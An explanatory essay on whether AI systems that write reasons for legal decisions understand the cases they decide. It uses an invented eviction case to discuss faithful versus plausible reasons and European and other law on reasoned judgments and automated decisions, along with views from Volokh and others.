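# Whether AI that explains its outputs has the understanding that judging requires

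## Explaining, justifying and understanding a judgment

In automated adjudication, an AI system decides a legal dispute or entitlement, and no human decides it afresh. In AI-assisted judging, a human judge decides and signs, but uses AI to research the law, recommend an outcome or draft the text. Both practices are debated now because language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write judgments that set out facts, law and reasons much as a judge would. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such reasons are good enough to decide a person's liberty, home or livelihood, and whether the system must understand the case for them to be good enough. *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment that gave a language model the same cases as a group of human judges under nearly identical conditions, concludes that whether AI will replace judges may depend less on AI's progress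 than on old puzzles in legal philosophy.

### An invented eviction case

In an invented case, a landlord asks a court for possession of a flat because the tenant owes four months' rent. The court may order her out, or it may suspend the order if she is likely to pay the arrears within a reasonable time. She has offered to pay the current rent plus a quarter of a month's rent each month, which would clear the debt in sixteen months. An AI system processes the file and scores the risk of further default at 78 out of 100. Its threshold for recommending eviction is 60, so it recommends eviction and writes two fluent pages of reasons. These cover the rent ledger, the rule on suspension and her irregular payments since the spring, and conclude that she is unlikely to pay steadily for sixteen months.

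The tenant had also missed the first hearing because she was in hospital, and a letter from the ward is in the file. Neither the hearing nor the letter appears in the two pages, yet the score depends heavily on her attendance. Changing the attendance entry alone from "no" to "yes" lowers the score from 78 to 45.

This is automated adjudication if the order is issued on the basis of the recommendation, and AI-assisted judging if a judge reads the file, thinks the matter through and signs. When a judge signs after a glance, the case falls between the two and is hard to classify.

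### Four things that can come apart

A correct result is the outcome that the law requires on the true facts. Eviction may well be correct here. If the illness cost the tenant her job and she has little prospect of another, she probably cannot clear the arrears in any reasonable time, and the court should let the landlord have the flat. The system would then have reached the right result by counting against her a hearing she missed while in hospital. A result can be correct without reasons to support it. In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) imagine an absurdly complex machine-learning system that adds two whole numbers between 1 and 100 and has given the right answer several million times. They suggest that probably nobody would question it, because its answers are the expected ones. Eviction is a harder case than addition, partly because once the court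 evicts the tenant, no one can find out whether she would have kept up the instalments.

An explanation is an account of what produced an output. A short, true explanation of the score of 78 is that the attendance entry pushed it over the threshold. This explains the recommendation but does not justify it, since missing a hearing while in hospital is no evidence that a person will not pay her rent. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes the same point with a simple, transparent formula for allocating donor organs, which is fair in every respect except that it marks a patient down for driving a red sports car. Anyone can see exactly how the formula works, and they lose trust in it because they can see that penalty.

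A justification is an account of why an outcome is right under the law and the facts found. It need not have played any part in producing the decision. Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Their legal example is a judge who must decide whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the American Clean Water Act covers wetlands. Whether or not the judge wants to protect wetlands, the reading has to be judged on the arguments for it, such as how wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. They add that appeal judges likewise review the reasons the trial judge gave, not what really moved him, though evidence of a bribe would be an exception.

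So the two pages in the eviction case might be a good justification, even though the missed hearing is what led to the decision. They might also justify the wrong result, because a justification starts from the facts found. If the landlord forgot to enter two payments in the ledger, the argument on page two can be flawless and the tenant will still lose a home she should have kept.

Understanding is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it is. As a working definition, to understand a case is to grasp how its facts, the rules and the outcome depend on one another, well enough to handle the case when the facts change. Someone who understands the eviction case knows that attendance matters only as evidence of whether the tenant will pay, and that the hospital letter therefore cancels that evidence. They also know that the letter can count against the tenant. If she has recovered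 and gone back to work, the cause of the arrears is over, but if her illness is chronic, the letter may be the landlord's best evidence. A system that had only learned to lower the score whenever a hospital letter appeared would get one of these situations right and the other wrong.

A judge can understand all of this and still reach the wrong result because a witness lied about the tenant's wages. He can understand it and write only one line of reasons, which does little to justify the result. He may also be unable to give a true account of why he decided as he did.

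The reverse combination, explanation and justification without understanding, is more troubling. A clerk with a checklist, an accurate ledger and a well-drafted template can produce a correct order, a true explanation of it (the checklist) and a sound legal justification, yet have no idea what should change if the arrears turned out to be a benefit office's mistake. Courts already come uncomfortably close to this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, meaning judgment against someone who never responded. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen statutory requirements. They may understand debt law very well, but four minutes leaves them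 little time to understand anyone's case. Anyone who wants to exclude machines for lack of understanding has to account for that.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

Stated reasons are those written in the judgment or given by the AI system. The basis of a decision is the set of considerations that actually settled it, whether or not anyone states them. Stated reasons are faithful when they match the basis. They are plausible when readers find them convincing, whether or not they are faithful.

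The two pages are plausible but unfaithful. A printout reading "78, of which 33 for non-attendance" would be far more faithful, but no competent lawyer would find it a convincing ground for eviction. Reasons can also be unfaithful even if every statement in them is true. The ledger, the rule and the irregular payments can all be exactly as described.

The harm appears when the tenant tries to challenge the decision. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision on its facts, law or method, and hers depends on knowing what to dispute. After reading the two pages, she will collect payslips and draw up a better repayment plan. She will probably not mention the hospital letter, the one document that could have taken the score below 60, because nothing in those pages suggests that the hearing mattered.

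Plausible reasons can be unsound as well as unfaithful. A language model can cite an invented precedent in the same tone as a real one, an error called hallucination. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how language models handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court cases containing hallucinated material, 1,264 of them from 2026. The paper also reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up, but this does not expose an unfaithful reason, because everything it refers to may be real.

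### Two kinds of system

The system in the eviction case combines two kinds of AI that raise different problems. One produces the score, and the other writes the two pages.

A scoring model turns a fixed list of facts about a person into a number. Its developers give it records of many past tenancies (months of arrears, income, earlier defaults, attendance at hearings) and what happened afterwards, and a training procedure finds the combination of those facts that best predicts default. In a large model, the facts interact in so many ways that even the developers cannot simply read off why one tenant scored 78. The score comes without reasons, so a court that wants them needs a separate step to produce an after-the-fact explanation. Methods for doing this belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems comprehensible to people. A well-known one, LIME, builds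 a simple formula that gives the same answer as the model in one person's case and reports its weights, so that a refused borrower might learn how much more income would have secured the loan. Babic and colleagues object that the formula only rationalises the decision. It is a different model from the one that decided, and it holds only for cases close to that person's, much as a straight line matches a curve only near the point where they touch.

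Language models learn from an enormous body of writing how passages continue, and further training adapts them to tasks such as answering questions. A language model could take in the tenant's whole file, including the hospital letter, and produce a recommendation with reasons instead of a score. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one respect this is plainly an improvement on the scoring model, since a page of prose can discuss the hospital letter, which an entry marked "attended: no" leaves out. But the model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match the basis of the recommendation. Worledge and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, warn that explanations written by language models are not necessarily faithful, and that free-form explanations can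 make people rely more on wrong recommendations. The assistant they built for the Los Angeles court therefore attaches quotations and tables from the case file to each recommendation, which a reader can check against the file without knowing what happened inside the model.

### What makes judging high-stakes

People accept opaque software in many settings, but courts are different, partly because they coerce people. If an evicted tenant does not leave, officers will remove her, and she has not agreed to any of it. Worledge and colleagues describe how, in ordinary civil cases, debt judgments lead to deductions from wages, evictions to homelessness, and both to further unemployment and illness.

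Court decisions are also hard to undo. The tenant may be able to appeal, but an appeal seldom starts the case over. Babic and colleagues say that in many kinds of review in the American federal courts, the appeal judges accept the trial court's findings of fact. A finding that she stayed away from the hearing without excuse could therefore still count against her on appeal. Suing the judge is unlikely to help either. According to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026), a court ruled in August 2026 that judicial immunity covers a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI in an order.

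The parties also dispute the facts, which reach the court piecemeal. The landlord says that he recorded every payment, and the tenant says that he didn't. Often only one side turns up. Defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, so the creditor's papers are frequently all that the court has. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 such cases in which the court had granted default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded less in 10%. Human reviewers had let those cases through, which is relevant to whether we should expect perfection from a machine.

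The law is often open-ended. Formalism means deciding by the legal rule or precedent and disregarding legally irrelevant features of the parties. It is a good guide to part of the eviction case, since the judge should ignore the landlord's rudeness. But formalism cannot settle whether sixteen months is "a reasonable time", or how probable "likely" is. Somebody has to judge that, and the tenant will want to know why the judgment went against her. This is why the law demands a reasoned decision, one for which the decision-maker must give reasons. Brożek and colleagues note that a court's reasons must generally cover the facts, the legal provisions and the parties' arguments.

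### AI in the courts in late 2026

Courts have so far adopted AI-assisted judging. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits the courts to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". The statement bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, and the pilots have covered only lower-risk work such as summaries, transcripts and chronologies. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts have set a similar limit, after a judge there issued a decision containing invented case law.

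Two of California's largest courts are testing AI on work closer to the judgment itself. Since February 2026, the Los Angeles court has been testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that writes research memos and draft orders, and Riverside County is testing it too, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The tool uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and also helps with tentative rulings, according to HSJ Chronicle's article of the same title. Judges have used it mainly in civil and probate matters, though the courts have also discussed using it in criminal cases.

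American federal judges are warier of AI, or at least slower to adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of them in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and the most common use by far was legal research. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of users could be lower. AI is also changing the filings judges receive, whether or not they use it themselves. More than a third of the civil suits outside debt collection filed this year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties show signs of AI use, according to Stanford research described in KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

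### Four views

People disagree about whether courts should go further and let a system like the one in the eviction case decide. Some think it is enough that the system evicts the right tenants and that its two pages of reasons satisfy a competent lawyer. For them, what happened inside the system has no legal relevance. Others hold that a judgment must rest on the reasons it states, and they would reject the two pages, however well argued, because they conceal the missed hearing. Others believe a judge must be a person, who can answer to the tenant for evicting her. Still others care most about whether the tenant can use the reasons to challenge the decision, and they would apply that test to machines and human judges alike.

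## What the law requires: reasoned judgments and explanations of automated decisions

After losing her flat, the tenant in the eviction case might ask the court why the law and the facts lead to an eviction. She might also ask whoever runs the scoring system what it did with her data. These questions are easy to confuse, but in Europe the duty to answer the first comes from human rights law, and the duty to answer the second comes from data protection law and the EU's AI Act. An answer can meet one duty without meeting the other at all.

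### The judge's duty to state reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states, entitles people to a fair hearing when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against those states, has interpreted "fair" to require courts to give the parties reasons for their decisions, although the article does not mention reasons. If a court does not give them, the state is answerable in Strasbourg. EU law imposes the same duty under Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

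The leading case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), concerned an eviction. Eusebio Ruiz Torija had rented a bar in Madrid since 1960. In 1988 his landlord sued to end the lease because the bar contained gaming machines belonging to a third party, which he regarded as unauthorised subletting. Ruiz Torija argued that the machines were lawful and, at the end of his pleading, that the claim was out of time, because the limit was fifteen years and he had kept various amusement machines for far longer. The first court found for him without considering the time limit. The appeal court reversed the decision and evicted him, also without mentioning the time limit. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld this approach, reasoning that the appeal court had implicitly rejected the time-limit argument by ruling on the subletting.

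The Strasbourg judges disagreed by eight votes to one. They held that Article 6 does not require a detailed answer to every argument, and that how much a court must say depends on the kind of decision and the circumstances. But Ruiz Torija had made this argument clearly and in writing, with evidence, and if it was right the landlord had to lose. The argument was also legally separate from subletting, so what the appeal court wrote about subletting could not answer it. It needed "a specific and express reply". Without one, nobody could tell whether the appeal court had overlooked the argument or rejected it, or on what grounds.

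The ruling was narrow. The judges declined to consider whether the time-limit argument was any good. They also awarded Ruiz Torija none of the nearly 30 million pesetas he claimed for financial loss, because they could not guess how a properly reasoned appeal would have ended. Even so, one judge dissented. Bernhardt (1994), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bernhardt*, argued that national courts need considerable flexibility in selecting the arguments and reasons that matter, and that an international court should criticise them only in more or less obvious cases.

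The European Court of Human Rights still applied the same test in *Vorobyova v. Ukraine* (2026). A widow had sued for a debt under a promissory note made out to her late husband. The borrower admitted signing the note but said he had repaid most of the loan. She won at trial. On appeal, he argued that she had never produced the original note, and she replied that she had shown it at a hearing, citing the pages of the trial record. The appeal court, sitting without the parties, stated that she had filed no reply and dismissed her claim because the original was missing. The European Court found a breach because the appeal court had ignored her reply and had not explained why the original mattered when the borrower admitted issuing the note. It awarded her €1,500. An AI system that left her reply out of its summary of the file could easily produce the same judgment.

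Even so, the minimum is low. A court may sometimes adopt the lower court's reasons, and it may reject an argument by implication if the context makes the rejection clear. The European Court of Human Rights even accepts jury verdicts without reasons, provided that other safeguards let the accused understand them. A few questions do require an express answer. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash News*, a December 2025 judgment against Germany, in the case of a Mr Gondert, held that a court whose decisions are final must give reasons if it refuses a party's request to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice.

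The European duty to give reasons is largely formal. A judgment must give reasons on the points that could decide the case, but the reasons need not be correct. The European Court of Human Rights reviews their substance only when a national court's findings seem arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable. Some countries, including Brazil and Mexico, require fuller reasoning.

*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) identifies three goals behind judges' duty to give reasons: transparency, accountability and legitimacy. Reasons make a judgment transparent when the parties and the public can see how the judge reached the decision. They make the judge accountable because an appeal court or a newspaper can hold the judge to what the judgment says. They lend legitimacy to judges, most of whom are unelected, by showing that the decision rests on law, not personal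 preference. Hendrickx studied judges who draft with AI that generates text, and found that using it can both strengthen and weaken this legitimacy.

Unfaithful reasons affect these goals differently. An appeal court can correct a bad argument whether or not it influenced the judge, so some accountability survives. Transparency suffers more, because if the two pages in the eviction case hide the missed hearing, they give the tenant reasoning that nobody used to reach the order. Yet no settled rule requires judges to disclose what actually influenced them, and lawyers disagree about whether one should. Hendrickx considers a stronger duty for judges who use AI, which could require them to disclose which system they used and at what stage, how far they adopted its output, and whether it changed their first view of the case. A judge could disclose all of this without revealing private motives.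 Explaining how the system works internally would be harder, since few judges have the training.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data owes duties to that person. The law calls this organisation the "controller". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A court that wanted to automate evictions would need such a law, with suitable safeguards in it.

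Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a controller must tell people who ask whether it makes automated decisions about them, and must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

A company could try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. It outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank made the decision, not the agency. The Court held that producing the score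 is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank, which would owe her one, would not have the information to give it.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the customer's data to reach the result. IDPC, Malta's data protection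 authority, summarises this as a description that lets people understand which of their data were used in the decision.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Sending the formula would not be enough, because hardly anyone could use it. A controller that claims trade secrecy must put the disputed information before a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the controller's interest against the customer's.

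The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful to what happened to this person's data, which Strasbourg has never quite demanded of a judgment. A sensible account of creditworthiness in general, or of how such decisions usually go, is not enough. But the explanation need not justify the decision. A controller could truthfully explain that it marked someone down for an absurd reason and satisfy Article 15 in full, though it might well break other rules.

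The GDPR applies to courts as well as companies, but national law may restrict rights under it in order to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. A separate directive covers data in criminal cases.

### The AI Act's rules for courts

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by how much harm they could do. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to assist judicial authorities "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to concrete facts. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But a recital only helps to interpret the law and is not binding by itself, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include automated adjudication.

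Carnat argues in *Automation as Delegation of Power* that a court that introduces AI may in fact delegate part of its power to decide, even if a judge still signs the decision. She finds two gaps in the Act's protection against this. One is an exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies and must document the assessment. Authorities can reassess it later, but no third party has to verify it before the system goes on sale. Carnat points out that "material" influence is hard to define when so little is known about how generated text affects a judge's reasoning. Systems that profile people, such as one that scores a tenant's risk of default, never qualify for the exemption.

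The other gap is that the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, and general-purpose chatbots have no specific intended purpose. Carnat sees a partial remedy in Article 25, under which an organisation that puts such a system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. She doubts that an individual judge could perform those duties and thinks the public authority responsible for the court, such as a justice ministry, should take them on.

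Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation that is broader than the GDPR's in that it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies even if a judge has read the file and thought hard about it. The "deployer" of a high-risk system, the organisation that uses it, owes the explanation to anyone subject to a decision based on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

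On Carnat's reading, the deployer should explain the particular decision, not just the system in general, and say how far the human decision-maker was free to override the output. People get an explanation only if they request one, so the right is of little use to those who do not know that AI played a part. Carnat therefore ties it to the separate duty in Article 26(11) to inform people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system.

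The Act originally set all of this to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the rules for systems of this kind start on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation arguably kept its earlier date, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

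### A secret score and an automatic letter

None of these European rules applies to the American case *State v. Loomis* (2016) or the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), but both cases test the points that the rules leave vague.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two offences involving a car that the police linked to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis could see his scores and check the answers they were based on, but he couldn't see how the tool weighted those answers because the company treated that as a trade secret. He argued that this denied him due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

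The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the sentencing judge had later said he would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. The court also set conditions on using these scores. Judges may consider a score, but it may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing scores must also carry written warnings, including that the weighting is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not the individual. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem.

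The decision permits a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain, as long as the judge's other reasons would support the sentence without it. This mostly tests whether the sentence can be justified. It also limits how much the score may influence the judge, but that limit is hard to check. In *Loomis*, the evidence was the judge's own statement about what he would have done. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a European data controller could not have relied on secrecy alone to refuse an explanation, though that ruling concerns credit scoring, not criminal sentencing.

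*Pintarich* concerned a different problem, whether there can be a decision if nobody made up their mind. The tax office wrote to an Australian taxpayer that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would include the interest on his debt if he paid it by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him that he still owed the interest, because no one had decided to waive it. An officer had entered information into a computer system, which had generated the letter from a template.

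Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with how authorities now decide things, which increasingly involves no human mental process. He also thought that people who receive a clear official letter should be able to rely on it, and that an authority should not be able to disown its letter by showing that no mental process lay behind it.

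The majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* gives the tenant a limited argument: if no human mind concluded that she should go, nobody has decided to evict her. But the case concerned a tax official, not a court, and some Australian statutes provide that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. The mental process that the majority required is also minimal, since an official who glances at a screen and clicks "approve" has reached a conclusion. And the requirement hurt the taxpayer, who lost the benefit of a letter after paying a great deal of money to meet its terms. Kerr's approach would have protected him, but it would also make it easier to treat a fully automated eviction as a valid decision.

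### The eviction order under both duties

Suppose the eviction case comes before a court in an EU country. If the tenant argued only that she could clear the arrears in sixteen months, the two pages address that, and a complaint to Strasbourg about the reasons would probably fail. The complaint would be much more likely to succeed if she had argued that her illness caused the arrears and was now over. That argument bears directly on whether she is likely to pay, and accepting it could have led the court to suspend the order. Two pages that did not address it would be much like the appeal judgment in Madrid.

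The missed hearing hardly comes up under this duty, because the two pages do not rely on it and so nobody can criticize how the court weighed it. If the court admitted that the tenant's absence had been the deciding factor, its judgment would be more faithful but much easier to overturn, because an appeal judge would see the hospital letter in the file and ask what the absence proved. The duty to state reasons therefore gives the court, if anything, a reason to leave the missed hearing out.

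Other parts of Article 6 may help the tenant more. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article (August 2024 edition) lists cases in which national courts relied on material that a party had not seen. In one, a lower court had sent the appeal court a note meant to influence it. The European Court found a breach even though the note contained no new facts or arguments. The tenant could make much the same objection if the judge saw the score of 78 and she did not. The Court also found a breach where a judge refused to adjourn after a party had gone to hospital in an emergency and his lawyer could not attend. But that ruling would help the tenant only if the court had dealt with something important at the first hearing and refused to wait for her.

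Under the GDPR, her right to an explanation depends on what the judge did. If the order went out automatically, Article 22 applies, and the body that runs the system must explain the order to her on request. If a judge signed it after a glance, SCHUFA suggests the same result, because the court drew strongly on the score. The explanation would have to reveal that the attendance entry was used in the calculation. It would help her most to learn that a "yes" in that entry would have taken her score below the threshold, because she would then know to bring the hospital letter. The EU Court had this kind of information in mind.

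Not every after-the-fact explanation would satisfy the law. LIME's formula only imitates the scoring model, and it is doubtful whether an imitation counts as the procedure "actually applied". Running the real model again with one entry changed avoids that objection, but it explains only the score, not the two pages.

If the judge read the file and thought the matter through, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the person affected would need to rely on Article 86. The court would then have to explain to her what the system contributed and the main elements of the decision. On Carnat's reading, that explanation should include how free the judge was to disregard the recommendation. If the court replied with only the two pages, it would leave out the system's role.

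Under the GDPR, a controller has a month to answer a request, and can sometimes take two more. Before the answer arrives, the time for an appeal may run out and the tenant may have left the flat.

### Understanding, faithful reasons or adequate text

None of these rules requires the decision-maker to understand the case. The European Court of Human Rights comes closest, since according to its guide, national courts must conduct "a proper examination of the submissions, arguments and evidence" that the parties put forward. One could argue that a judge or machine with no idea what the hospital letter meant could not properly examine it. But the Court generally has to infer from the judgment and the record alone whether a proper examination took place. If a system reliably answered every decisive argument, the Court would have little evidence of any failure to understand.

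Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it automatically. A judge could do both while knowing nothing about the tenant, because the required understanding is of the system rather than the case. Recital 61 calls for a human to make the decision but not to understand it, so a judge who spends four minutes on each file might satisfy the recital.

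The law requires faithful explanations in one area, the automated use of personal data, where the controller must describe what it actually did. Article 86 may extend this requirement to a system's role in a human decision, depending on how courts read "main elements". For judgments, written reasons are usually enough if they address the decisive points and are not arbitrary.

Some lawyers think that the duty to state reasons already requires more than adequate text. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), argues that a court's power to bind the parties depends on a justification that a human judge has written and can defend. He thinks statistical systems cannot supply one because they produce correlations, not reasons specific to the case. *Ruiz Torija* supports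 the demand for case-specific reasons but gives less support to the demand for a human author, because the ruling did not depend on who had drafted the appeal judgment. Whether the "tribunal" that Article 6 promises must consist of human beings is a separate question. But the Strasbourg judges did object that nobody could tell from the Madrid judgment what the appeal court's reasons had been. A tenant who could prove that the stated reasons in her case were not the real ones could make the same objection, and the court might then have to require more than adequate text. She would probably need to use the GDPR to get that proof.

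## The view that accurate results and persuasive reasons are enough

Some lawyers think the law should require only adequate text. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) argues on this basis that courts should accept an AI judge if its opinions persuade experts at least as often as human judges' opinions do. He offered the argument as a thought experiment and described AI legal analysis at the time as a field in its infancy. Language models have since made the early stages of the thought experiment fairly ordinary.

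### From interpreter to judge

Volokh starts with the courtroom interpreter, because hardly anyone would object to automating that job. Human interpreters are expensive and often scarce, and they make mistakes. If software's mistakes are no more frequent or serious than theirs, a court has little reason to refuse it. A witness who needs her Spanish translated into English will not care much whether the software understands Spanish.

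Volokh's next example is a program that writes briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court. It reads the documents, works out the legal issues and argues for the client. The client may wonder whether the program really understands the precedents, but he is paying for a brief that persuades the judge. Volokh suggests calling such a program "effective" rather than "intelligent".

The same program could then work for the judge, as a staff attorney does. At first the judge would decide and the program would draft the opinion. Later the program would also recommend the result. For each possible result r, it would write M(r), the most persuasive opinion it can produce for that result. It would estimate P(M(r)), how persuasive the judge will find that opinion, and submit the opinion with the highest score. In the eviction case, it would write one opinion ordering the tenant out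 and another suspending the order, and give the judge whichever scored better. The tool being tested in Los Angeles and Riverside County already does some of a staff attorney's work.

Volokh's last step is to promote the program once judges find that they almost never have to revise its drafts. He compares this to a law firm, where partners check a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust her enough to make her a partner, and then mostly stop checking. He accepts that the United States would have to amend its constitutions first, and he suggests starting with arbitration, where businesses could agree to an AI decision.

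Each step looks small, but the last one removes the person who could reject the work. It also changes what counts as success, because a brief that persuades a judge of something false serves the client well, while a persuasive but false opinion fails everyone except the winner. The argument therefore depends heavily on how a court would find out whether the program was fit for that last step.

### The Henry Test

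Volokh proposes a blind comparison named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill in a race. He points out that the railway only needed a drill that could beat the average worker, not John Henry. He argues that an AI judge should likewise only have to match the average judge or, for a supreme court, the average serious candidate for that court.

Ten human judges and the program might each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as well as the average human judge's did. The *Judge AI* experiment compared decisions, not how persuasive the opinions were.

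The panel judges opinions by whether they persuade, because lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and one lawyer may find several answers defensible. Each panel member can still say whether an opinion led them to agree with its result. Volokh distinguishes being persuaded from admiring a clever argument while remaining unconvinced. Someone persuaded by an opinion believes that its result is legally correct, and would find it odd to add that the opinion's author is bad at judging.

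He gives the same answer to philosophers who say that a machine cannot truly follow rules. Suppose one program, Judge Hal, applies legal rules step by step, while another, Judge Robby, generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, he would choose Robby. He likewise argues that a panel that wants compassionate judgments can look for compassion in the opinions, whether or not the program that wrote them can feel anything.

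For findings of fact, Volokh would test accuracy instead of persuasiveness. The contestants would see documents and recordings of witnesses from cases in which the organisers know what happened, perhaps because decisive evidence surfaced later. This test could show how well a system spots a landlord's missing ledger entries. It would be less useful for predictions, such as whether an evicted tenant would have kept up her instalments.

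The panel would also need the case files, because if it read only the two pages in the eviction case, it would never learn of the hospital letter. Even with the file, the panel would have more trouble noticing what a well-written opinion leaves out than finding a flaw in what it includes.

### Supporting reasons and hidden motives

Volokh deliberately asks an AI judge for reasons that support its result, rather than for an explanation of how it reached that result. A true explanation might be a long series of mathematical operations that meant nothing to anyone. He thinks human judges are similar, since they often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness over another. The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in his reply, attacks the decision to ask for supporting reasons instead of the actual explanation, and legal theorists have defended it in several ways.

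Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend this view against Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argued in 2023 that administrative law is concerned with the reasons an official actually considered. On Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument, people are not black boxes, because anyone can ask them for their reasons and scrutinise the answers. Slosser and Olsen group the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with Sarid and Ben-Zvi. They reply that motives are hidden in the black box of the human mind and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies a decision. In their view, only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. They add that an official who has to elaborate on a decision must reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out her own anyway.

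Brożek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from psychology. They argue that most human decisions simply appear in the mind, and that reasoning mainly defends them afterwards. Engineers know how a learning algorithm looks for patterns, but no one knows how a brain does. If people may justify their decisions afterwards, machines may too. Brożek and colleagues propose a system with an "intuitive" part that learns from past cases and suggests a result, and a "rational" part that tries to build a legal justification for it. If the rational part fails, it can reject the result and have the intuitive part suggest another.

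The sociologist Esposito (2021) argues in *Transparency versus explanation* that explaining is a form of communication. People explain a decision by restating it in a way that gives listeners what they need, without revealing their neurons or their train of thought. Judges, for example, state the legal grounds for a ruling without describing how they arrived at it. But Esposito worries that machine explanations will be too precise, since lawyers challenge decisions partly by exploiting ambiguity. That was a reasonable worry in 2021, though language models can now give vague explanations.

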